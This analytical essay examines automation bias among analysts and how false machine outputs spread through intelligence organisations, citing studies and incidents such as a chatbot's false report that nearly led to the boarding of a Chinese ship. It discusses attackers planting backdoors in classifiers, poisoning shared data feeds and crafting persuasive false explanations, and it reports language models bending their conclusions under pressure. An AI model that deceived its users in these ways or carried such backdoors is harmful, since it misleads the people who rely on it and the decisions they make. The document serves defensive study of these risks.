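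Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study does not show this. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets three years later. Cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task, although the statistical model adjusts for both. The cadets were future officers who volunteered for a 12-minute survey, so their results may not apply to analysts at the end of a long shift. The design also could not measure errors of omission.

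The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two. A service would want its staff to trust tested systems more, but a model with a backdoor can pass its tests, and those staff would then trust it too.

### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems show how an organisation can encourage its staff to trust or distrust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can either recommend a launch or fire without human action.

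The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. These were two of only 11 Patriot launches, according to Breaking Defense. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. The Army psychologist John Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

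Missile attacks were also rare compared with aircraft flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the war brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile (an invented error rate), it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. Preparations for an attack on a neighbour are rare too, so even an accurate warning system will produce many false alarms.

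The Navy taught Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement and assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend.

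Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither a bias towards the machine nor a bias towards the human prevents accidents. The *Vincennes* case also suggests that a strong expectation can lead people to disregard a correct display, and an attacker could exploit this by making the display match the expectation. Still, two accidents fifteen years apart, in different services and kinds of combat, are not enough to isolate the effect of training. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both accidents more to flaws in how the military bought and developed the software than to the people operating it. Nobody attacked either system, so these cases are evidence about ordinary error.

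### Doctors, time pressure and explanations

Kahn and colleagues describe their survey of cadets as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The best comparison for experienced professionals is probably medicine, where specialists also interpret images and write reports that others act on.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

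*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) adds that pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that pathologists agreed more with AI advice the closer it came to their own estimate. Time pressure weakened this link, perhaps because hurried people accept advice whether or not it fits what they think. All three papers belong to the same line of research on pathologists, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

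The effort needed to correct an output also affects whether people accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI.

Language models add a further difficulty because they give reasons for their answers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that their fluent explanations make the output seem more credible. But according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, though they can increase it otherwise. An analyst can check "Eighteen launchers, marked here on the image" in a minute, but checking "The pattern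 of activity is consistent with preparations for an attack" might take a day, and the analyst may never learn whether it was true.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) comes closest to testing a deliberate attack on the reader. It paired wrong answers with explanations designed to persuade, and participants gave them nearly the same trust scores as right answers with honest explanations. When participants gave reasons for their trust, 14.4% of those under attack simply cited trust in the AI, compared with 10.6% otherwise. This is good evidence that a persuasive explanation can hide a wrong answer from someone who judges by the explanation. It doesn't show whether the same explanation would fool a specialist with access to the original documents.

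If confidence scores are accurate, they may be a simpler way for analysts to catch ordinary mistakes, since a low score marks an output to check. But an attacker who controls the input may be able to raise the score as well as change the output, as Lohn did with the altered photograph.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

The share of people who follow wrong advice ranges from 7% to nearly 100%. Profession does not explain this range, since pilots are at one end and pathologists at the other. The order of events may explain part of the variation.

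| Experiment | Subjects | Did they answer before seeing the advice? | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | No | 65% |
| Aviation Today | Pilots | No | Nearly all |
| Kahn and colleagues | Public, aged 25 or under | Yes | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Army cadets | Yes | 8% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Yes | 7% |

The last column combines different measures, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, the students had to steer throughout, and the pilots thought their aircraft was on fire. But the pattern fits earlier research, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

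This matters because analysts often see the machine's output first. They use summaries to avoid reading the documents and alerts to choose which images to open. In the worked example at the start, the analyst accepted half of all false counts. That rate seems reasonable for someone who reads the machine's summary first, but too high for someone who counts the launchers before reading it.

### Why a deliberate falsehood is harder to catch

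In most of these experiments, researchers inserted errors without regard to what each participant believed. An attacker can choose an error that fits the analyst's beliefs, which seems likely to raise the acceptance rate. This is an inference from the findings above, and none of these studies measured it.

Suppose 80% of a model's ordinary errors are absurd and analysts accept 5% of them, while the other 20% are plausible and analysts accept 80% of those. The average acceptance rate is then 20% (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8). If an attacker produces only plausible errors, analysts accept 80% of them, even though they are just as careful as before. The numbers are invented, but the effect appears whenever some errors are easier to believe than others and the attacker can tell which. The average acceptance rate in an experiment with random errors is therefore likely to be lower than the rate in a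 deliberate attack.

The attacker can also choose a subject the analyst cannot check. The rates of 8% and 18% for cadets and the public come from rounds in which the aircraft's distinguishing features were visible. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, because participants had no way to verify the advice. Many intelligence questions are like those harder rounds. Cloud may cover a base for a week, or a report may concern what a general said in private.

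A third option is to tell analysts what they already expect. The pathologists preferred advice close to their own estimates, and the *Vincennes* crew misread a correct display, which suggests that this would work. In the missile-base case, the analyst has spent a month reading angry speeches, and a count of eighteen launchers fits them well. The language model may reinforce the expectation. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models on data with known answers and found that the most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pressed towards a particular answer. An analyst who asks for "evidence of a build-up" may therefore get a summary that favours one, and a planted article would supply material to support it.

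This strategy is limited because a falsehood that matches what the analyst already believes is easy to accept but changes less. If she was going to write that an attack was likely, the false count only makes her more confident. If she was sure the base was quiet, a count of eighteen would change her conclusion, but it would probably also make her open the image. The attacker gains most when an analyst already leans towards a conclusion but lacks the evidence to state it. To find that moment, the attacker has to know something about what the analyst thinks, which is much harder than publishing an article.

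### Are analysts too sceptical for this to work?

Laboratory results from students may exaggerate the danger, because intelligence services train their staff to question sources and experienced people often distrust new software. The bigger problem may be that analysts will ignore useful tools. The findings on cadets and pathologists give this argument some support. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces may be unusually well placed to prevent over-reliance, because they control how their people train and have decades of experience with automated systems. She also warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security.

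Too much human control can also do harm, and Kahn uses the F/A-18 fighter jet to show that leaving control to a machine can be the right decision. When the jet takes off from an aircraft carrier, its pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than a person can.

Scepticism probably lowers the acceptance rate, but it may not last. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy was constantly very high than when it varied. Users have less and less reason to check a tool that keeps being right. This favours a patient attacker, who can wait to interfere until a false output would matter.

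Chat interfaces may also make analysts less cautious. Probasco and colleagues point out that military assistants answering in ordinary language encourage operators to think of them as human companions and to give them tasks on which the assistants haven't been tested. An analyst who has found that an assistant translates well may then ask it what the translated messages imply about the enemy's plans. Her experience justifies trusting its translations, but it doesn't show whether its forecasts are reliable.

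Distrust can also help an attacker. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people often stop using an automated aid after too many false alarms. The owner of the missile base could set out dummy launchers every few weeks and then remove them. Each time, the classifier would report a build-up, the analyst would investigate, and nothing would follow. By the time eighteen real launchers arrived, she might have stopped opening the alerts.

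## How does one false finding spread through an organisation?

Once an analyst accepts a false launcher count, others in her organisation start to use it, and most of them never see the satellite image. A cascade is the spread of one fault through successive steps, where the people or software at each step assume the previous result is correct. Whether a false count cascades depends partly on how careful each person is and partly on how the steps connect. Researchers have studied such connections mostly in industrial accidents.

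### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. He set it out in the book *Normal Accidents* and condensed it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. The reading notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) quote the book at length.

Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made the situation worse. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if a newcomer had not worked out the problem about two hours into the accident.

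Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. The first, interactive complexity, means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators do not expect. A fault in the middle of an assembly line has no unexpected effect near the end, but in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault can show up somewhere that seems unrelated.

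The second property is tight coupling, which means that steps have so little time or slack between them that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow, who took the term from mechanics, where it means that there is no give between two items. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and only one method reaches the goal. Spare staff and equipment exist only if someone planned for them. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise.

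A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people understand its failures even when they cannot stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can usually delay or retract a mistaken decision.

Perrow argues that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Every part of a system can fail, so designers add safeguards against the failures they foresee. In a complex system, two or more small failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, so the safeguards do not fit the situation and the staff misread it. With loose coupling, the staff have time to find out what is happening, but with tight coupling the damage spreads before they can. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, though they may be very rare.

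This makes the theory hard to test, since thirty years without an accident do not refute a claim that one will happen eventually. A competing school, high reliability theory, puts more weight on training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. But Perrow's two properties are useful even if accidents are not inevitable, because they show where to look for faults that spread.

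### How complex is analysis that uses machine learning?

The missile-base case has several of the features that Perrow lists as signs of complexity. One is common-mode connections, where one component serves several others. Here, the same language model may summarise reports for a dozen offices. Another is feedback loops, since the analyst's finished paper goes into a document store that the model will search next month. The case also involves indirect information and limited understanding. The analyst sees a count instead of a base, and even the classifier's engineers may be unable to explain why it counted a particular truck.

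Perrow also distinguishes processes that assemble things from processes that transform them. A faulty part in an assembled machine stays separate, so someone can find and replace it, whereas an impurity in a chemical process mixes with everything else. Analysis is more like the chemical process. Analysts use the number eighteen to judge what the rival intends, and a reader of that judgement can't easily tell how much it depended on the number.

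Much of the path from classifier to minister is simple. A false count follows the planned route from the classifier to the analyst, then to the reviewer and then to the minister. Perrow would call this a component failure, which he considers far more common than a normal accident and usually preventable. His theory of normal accidents applies better to hidden connections, such as when a reviewer compares two reports without knowing that both relied on the same classifier.

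### Does a theory of accidents fit a deliberate attack?

Nobody deliberately causes the accidents Perrow describes. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains that this matters because a reliable program has to work despite random errors, whereas a secure one has to withstand an intelligent opponent who repeatedly tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

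This difference undermines Perrow's explanation of why catastrophes are rare. He points out that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, but only one did. The gas leak there killed thousands of people. The US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, but in each case some other condition was missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood. An attacker can choose a time when the conditions coincide. Someone who wants the count of eighteen to succeed can send it in a week when cloud hides the base and the rival's leaders are making threats.

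Complexity also hinders the attacker. If the service's own staff don't know which offices reuse the classifier's count, an outsider is even less likely to know. The attacker can choose where the false count enters and roughly when, but has much less control over where it goes next. It might reach an office that has an agent inside the base. That risk matters more to an attacker who wants a particular brigade to move than to one who only wants confusion.

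In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) wrote that a strategic adversary can aim an attack, while most other software incidents are random. He also argued that the same design choices make a system vulnerable to both. In modular software, which consists of separate parts with few links between them, errors do not cascade easily and an intruder in one part has trouble reaching the rest. So the two properties remain a good guide to how far a deliberate falsehood could spread, although how often this happens depends on the attacker.

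### Caveats disappear in summaries

Suppose the classifier reports eighteen launchers with a low confidence score and a note that cloud hid a third of the base. The language model writes that imagery shows about eighteen launchers. The analyst writes that the number of launchers has tripled, which is consistent with preparations for an attack. The official who briefs the minister says that the rival seems to be preparing an attack. Each version is a fairly reasonable summary of the one before, but the minister isn't told about the cloud or the low score.

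In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow notes that loosely coupled organisations work partly because each office condenses what it knows, so that the others are not overwhelmed by detail. He also describes what can get lost in condensing, but organisations cannot avoid that loss by passing everything on.

In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling too early, the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island made later. An engineer from the company that built both reactors investigated and wrote a memo proposing that similar plants be warned. The memo moved slowly through the engineering side and then went to the customer service division, which dealt with anything that might interrupt a plant's operation. The engineers were worried about a much greater danger, damage to the reactor core. Months later one of them met the responsible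 manager at the water cooler and asked about the memo. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer did not know which problem he meant and let the matter drop. The company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow does not blame carelessness, because everyone handled the memo in the normal way and the manager had other work that looked more urgent. The nuclear regulator was also receiving about 2,000 incident reports a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them. A single case from the 1970s cannot show how often intelligence services lose caveats, but it suggests that adding more may not help, because a reviewer who reads fifty a day has to ignore most of them.

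Analysts have no settled way to express doubt about machine outputs, which makes the problem harder. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite what they learn from AI. One open question it lists is how much confidence should accompany a machine-generated finding.

### A machine's conclusion becomes an ordinary report

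Intelligence reports have a standard layout, with a date, a source line and a judgement in familiar terms. Readers have learned to trust that layout because trained people wrote the reports. If software fills in the same template, readers may trust its conclusions just as much.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps, has tried to prevent this. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, it puts a standard notice on AI-generated products stating that no human hands have touched them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this. The notice helps anyone who reads the product itself, but it is less likely to help someone who reads a different paper that quotes one number from it. It also doesn't fit reports that a person writes from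 a machine's summary, which may become the most common case.

Converting an output into text also hides mistakes that would be obvious in the image. In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks mentions a classifier that labelled a turtle as a rifle. Anyone who sees the image will notice the mistake, but a report that lists "one rifle" looks normal.

### Several teams reuse one output

Many people besides the analyst who watches the base use the count of eighteen launchers. One colleague enters it in a database of foreign forces. An economist uses it to estimate how many launchers the rival's factories produce, and a military planner adds twelve vehicles to a list of possible targets. None of them recounts the launchers, because that task belongs to someone else. The service would get little done without this division of labour.

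Reusing a finding would provide some protection if each new user looked at the original image. Danks gives two reasons why they may be unable to. Some sensors now do the first sorting and pass on only what looks unusual, so the system may not keep the original image. Even if it does, users may not have time to look at it.

The products that result also seem to support one another. A reviewer who doubts the count might check whether the rival could have built eighteen launchers, and find an economic paper estimating that its factories can produce that many. If the economist worked backwards from the count, the paper adds no evidence for it. The reviewer has done what a good reviewer should do and has become more confident in a false count. This is close to what Perrow means by an unexpected interaction, since nobody intended the economic paper to depend on the imagery.

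### Many organisations depend on one model or data feed

Reports can share an error even if nobody copies anything. Two agencies might each buy their own satellite images of the base and run the same classifier on them. If the classifier has a backdoor that responds to a marking on a roof, both agencies will count eighteen. Their provenance records will correctly show two separate images taken on different days, but a source line may not mention the model that both agencies used. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

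Sharing data and models is often official policy. In *Securing Machine Learning Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, Morgan Livingston argues that the Pentagon's aim of sharing data and models conflicts with its security. A central data store is an attractive target for poisoning, and an office that passes on a compromised model spreads the compromise. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, Herpig (2019) warned that when models rely on one another, compromising one may automatically cause wrong decisions by those that follow. In the missile-base case, the language model gets a number from the classifier with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

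Hershkovitz points out that analysts and models both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, so both may rely on the same corrupted material. An analyst who checks a model's claim against an encyclopedia might be reading the page the model learned it from.

Missing information spreads in the same way and is even less likely to be discovered. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. According to The Cipher Brief, this lets analysts sort through millions of messages and focus on the relevant ones. If the software wrongly discards a message, every agency that relies on the selection has the same gap, and comparing their reports will not reveal it.

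A shared model is arguably less dangerous than it sounds. In 2011 Perrow asked why there had not been far more failures when about 90% of operating systems came from Microsoft. He answered that the operating system is only one layer, and users had millions of different combinations of networks, firewalls and antivirus software, so few faults could affect everyone. Agencies that share a language model likewise give it different instructions and documents, and they have other sources to compare with its output. The model may also give different answers to the same question, as Mistral did about Volnoye, and two agencies that compare answers might notice.

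Differences in users' software settings protect best against attacks that need precise technical conditions. They protect less against a false statement in a shared data feed, because every user's software will read the statement correctly, whatever its settings.

### Reports return as new evidence

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but come from the same source. Typically, one intelligence service tells an ally something, the ally includes it in a report without naming the origin, and the first service treats that report as confirmation. The problem is much older than machine learning, and it contributed to the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

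In the missile-base case, the analyst's assessment goes to an allied service and into her own service's document store. Someone mentions it to a journalist, who writes that officials are worried about a build-up. The attacker does nothing more over the next month, but when the analyst then asks the language model what is known about the base, it finds the ally's report, the news article and her own assessment, and writes that several sources indicate a build-up.

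Language models probably make this loop faster and harder to notice. A search tool returns documents that closely match the question, and the best match will often be the service's own previous paper on the base. Analysts could sometimes recognise a recycled report by a repeated phrase or an odd spelling of a name, but a model's summary rewords the text and removes such traces. This is an inference from how the tools work, as no public study seems to have measured how often AI tools cause circular reporting inside an intelligence service.

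### How much does circular reporting distort a judgement?

Bayes' rule shows how far a belief should move when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a source would report a build-up 60% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there was not, its report has a likelihood ratio of 6.

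Before any reports arrive, the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance of a build-up at the base, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three reports of a build-up then reach her. If they are independent, she should multiply the odds by 6 for each one, which gives 216 to 19, or a chance of about 92%. If all three derive from one machine output, they are one piece of evidence and she should multiply by 6 only once, which gives 6 to 19, or a chance of 24%.

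A minister might well ask for another satellite pass at 24% and move a brigade at 92%. The same mistake can also build up over time. If the analyst's own paper comes back to her each month and she counts it as new evidence each time, her estimate rises from 24% to 65% in the second month and 92% in the third.

In practice she will rarely know whether the reports share a source. Averaging 24% and 92% would be wrong, because the agreement between the reports is evidence about whether they do. If there is no build-up, three independent sources will all report one by mistake in only 1 of 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while a single shared source will produce three false reports in 1 of 10. So even a small suspicion of a common source should lower her confidence considerably.

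| Chance that the three reports share one source | Chance that the build-up is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 24% |

These results depend on the invented rates of 60% and 10%, but the steep fall near the top of the table will appear whenever honest sources rarely make the same mistake independently.

Even 24% is too high if someone may be tampering with the classifier. Suppose the analyst believes that, when the base is quiet, there is a 30% chance that an attacker is forcing a false count. The classifier would then report a build-up at a quiet base 37% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 1.6, and the report raises her estimate only from 5% to 8%.

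Treating every set of reports as one source would also be a mistake. If the three reports are independent and the analyst counts them as one, she will write 24% when she should write 92%, and the minister may ignore a real threat. Many derived reports are partly independent. An allied analyst who received the count but also opened the image has added evidence about the classifier's accuracy, though not about whether the launchers are dummies.

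### Is analysis tightly coupled?

Livingston writes that organisations should expect normal accidents because AI is complex and tightly coupled. This is plausible for the software, where a classifier can send its count straight to a language model in seconds, with no person in between. It is much less clear that the claim holds for the organisation around the software.

According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, for someone to validate the sources or for a superior to approve the paper. In Perrow's terms, this delay is slack. Most analytical work is closer to his example of a university than to his example of a nuclear plant, because analysts can usually delay a paper, ask another office or rewrite a conclusion.

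Slack depends on the kind of decision. The table compares crisis warning, the choice of targets and long-range national estimates, which assess questions such as how a rival's missile programme will develop over the next ten years. Services rarely publish their timings, so the entries are judgements about typical cases.

| | Crisis warning | Targeting | Long-range national estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
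| Time between finding and use | Minutes to a day or two | Minutes in a fast operation, weeks for a planned strike | Months |
| Who reviews the finding | A duty officer and perhaps one senior colleague | An operator and a commander, often with a legal adviser | Analysts and managers from many agencies |
| Can the decision be undone? | Partly, though the rival may already have reacted | Until the strike, but not afterwards | Usually, by issuing a new estimate |

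A national estimate is loosely coupled on all three counts. An agency that doubts the launcher count has weeks to ask for another satellite pass. The main danger is complexity, because an estimate draws on hundreds of reports from many agencies, so there are many opportunities for circular reporting. Adding reviewers helps only if they have different sources.

In crisis warning, few people handle a finding, so its path is easier to trace, but they have little time to trace it. If a minister moves a brigade because of a false finding, the minister can recall it the next day, but the other side will still know that it moved.

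The time available to check a finding varies most in targeting. Staff can check a planned target for weeks, but in the earlier Maven illustration they had 72 seconds. A mistaken strike is also the only one of these outcomes that nobody can reverse. A false finding is therefore most dangerous in fast targeting, although the attacker must also get the timing right.

Perrow identifies another difficulty for organisations that are both complex and tightly coupled. They need central control because processes move fast and only people at the top see the whole system. But they also need people lower down to make decisions, because parts of the system interact unexpectedly and only those close to the work can make sense of a small anomaly. In a crisis, an imagery analyst might notice that eighteen launchers would not fit in the base's sheds, but the people deciding about the brigade are in another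 building and want a number.

### How the search for speed removes slack

Officials mostly promote machine learning as a way to save time. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (ISS Tracker) quotes an NGA official who wants some information to reach analysts within minutes instead of hours, so they can quickly pass it to decision-makers.

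Faster processing can make a manager see review as the main source of delay, even when review takes no longer than before. Suppose a finding used to need two days of processing and one day of review, so review was a third of the delay. If software cuts processing to ten minutes, review makes up over 99% of the delay, and a manager who wants still faster results has almost nothing else to cut.

A larger output adds to the pressure on reviewers. In NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), the director claimed a nearly eightfold rise in "key publication rates" over his three years in office. If the same number of reviewers had to read eight times as many papers, they could spend only an eighth as long on each. NGA may have hired more reviewers or shortened its papers, so this calculation indicates only the direction of the pressure.

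The time saved could also make analysis safer. If a machine's summary saves an analyst two days, she could spend half a day reading the originals and check more than she did before. Herpig suggested requiring a person to approve certain decisions before a system triggers further action, which deliberately puts slack back into an automated chain. Whether adopting ML tightens the coupling therefore depends on how managers use the saved time. Officials' public statements are about faster delivery, which suggests that much of the time will go towards delivering sooner, but statements of intent are weak evidence about daily practice.

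Loose coupling can also hurt the defender. Perrow observed that it muffles warnings, as it did with the memo about the cooling system. If a technician discovers that the classifier has been overcounting, the news has to pass through the same busy offices, each with its own priorities. If the organisation has automated its reports but not its corrections, coupling may be tight for the false count but loose for the warning about it.

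A false finding can also move from slow work into urgent work. Suppose the false count first appears in a long-range estimate. Reviewers have months to check the estimate but little reason to examine the count closely, because no decision depends on it. Six months later, a border incident makes the count important, and the duty officer has an hour to prepare a briefing. She copies the estimate's paragraph on the base because many agencies have already reviewed it and she has no time to check it again.

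## What do real incidents show?

Three incidents show how far false information can spread outside a laboratory. In spring 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Earlier that year, missiles hit an Iranian school that a US military database still listed as a naval facility. In 2013 hackers posted a false report from a news agency's Twitter account, and the US stock market fell within minutes. Only the 2013 incident involved an attacker, and it did not involve an intelligence analyst.

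### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

It began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, the headquarters for US special forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

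Four people told CNN that the US military moved to intercept a Chinese ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the ship's cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

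Nobody has alleged an attack. The chatbot made a common kind of error, often called a hallucination, in which a language model states something false as fact. Still, the false output passed most of the steps that an attacker's output would have to pass. The analyst accepted it, and the commanders who received the report treated it as accurate. If anyone reviewed the report in between, they did not catch the error. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which checks the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

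The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first, because it put a chatbot's answer in the familiar layout that readers trust. This step also didn't require the software to look for the mistake, since it can rewrite a text as a report without checking whether the text is true.

The United States had gone to war over its demand that Iran should not have nuclear weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Officers in the region therefore had good reason to look out for nuclear cargo, and a report of it may have seemed less surprising than it would have a year earlier. None of CNN's sources is quoted as giving this explanation, but it fits the experiments in which people accepted advice more readily when it was close to what they already thought.

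### Where did the chatbot's material come from?

The accounts differ on how the public and secret material came together, which matters for attackers. In most of them, the chatbot itself combined the two. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both.

The public record does not settle whether the chatbot searched for public material itself or the analyst chose it. If the chatbot searched, an outsider could have influenced its answer by publishing a false article about the ship. A single cargo ship's manifest is probably a data void, a topic on which a search finds little reliable material. If the analyst chose the material, an attacker would have had to get the false article past the analyst first.

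CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the distinction may matter less than it seems. A government tool would at least hold classified intercepts on a government network, but it would not necessarily interpret a manifest more accurately.

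### What stopped the boarding?

Officials found the error in time by going back to the underlying intelligence. The original material was evidently still available and clear enough to contradict the report.

None of the accounts explains why the officials looked again. They may have followed a rule that someone must recheck the intelligence before any boarding. If so, the safeguard worked, though very late, and would probably work again. Or one officer may have happened to have doubts and time to check them, in which case the next false report might get through. The risk differs greatly between the two cases, but the outcome doesn't show which one occurred.

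The planned boarding of a Chinese ship by force was also an extraordinary step that could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, and senior officials tend to question decisions that serious. They would not have questioned a false finding that only added a ship to a watch list. The episode is therefore weak evidence that late checks catch most errors, because errors that lead to routine decisions may never get a late check.

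### How good is the evidence about the ship?

The story relies on unnamed sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's request for comment, and no official account seems to be public. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false", but without knowing what the cargo was, an outsider can't tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear link or misread an ambiguous item, such as equipment with both civilian and military uses.

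At least ten other outlets have retold the story, all relying on CNN for the facts. One of these articles, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) in China's *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts on the danger of putting speed before verification. It adds no independent confirmation from the Chinese side, although the ship's owner presumably knows what was on board. Counting these articles as separate confirmations would be the same mistake as that of the analyst who treats three reports from one source as independent.

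The details also changed as the story spread. Israel National News cites two sources for the boarding party and two for the aircraft, but in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, all four sources describe both. TechRadar's headline has "nuclear arms" on board instead of components. TechRadar and The Indian Express attribute "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, while Israel National News attributes both quotes to one. Journalists working quickly from a published text made these small changes, all of which make the story sound firmer or more alarming than it was.

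One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. If so, the ship incident was less unusual, but the source was unnamed and gave no numbers, so the frequency is unknown. Several of CNN's sources also said that younger analysts trust the tools too readily, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The West Point experiment cannot test that claim because it compared cadets with civilians of about the same age.

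### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths. Later reports count 120 to 123 children among the dead. The figures may differ partly because the first includes adults.

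The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls and separate entrances had since cut it off from the military area, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. These changes were almost a decade old, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

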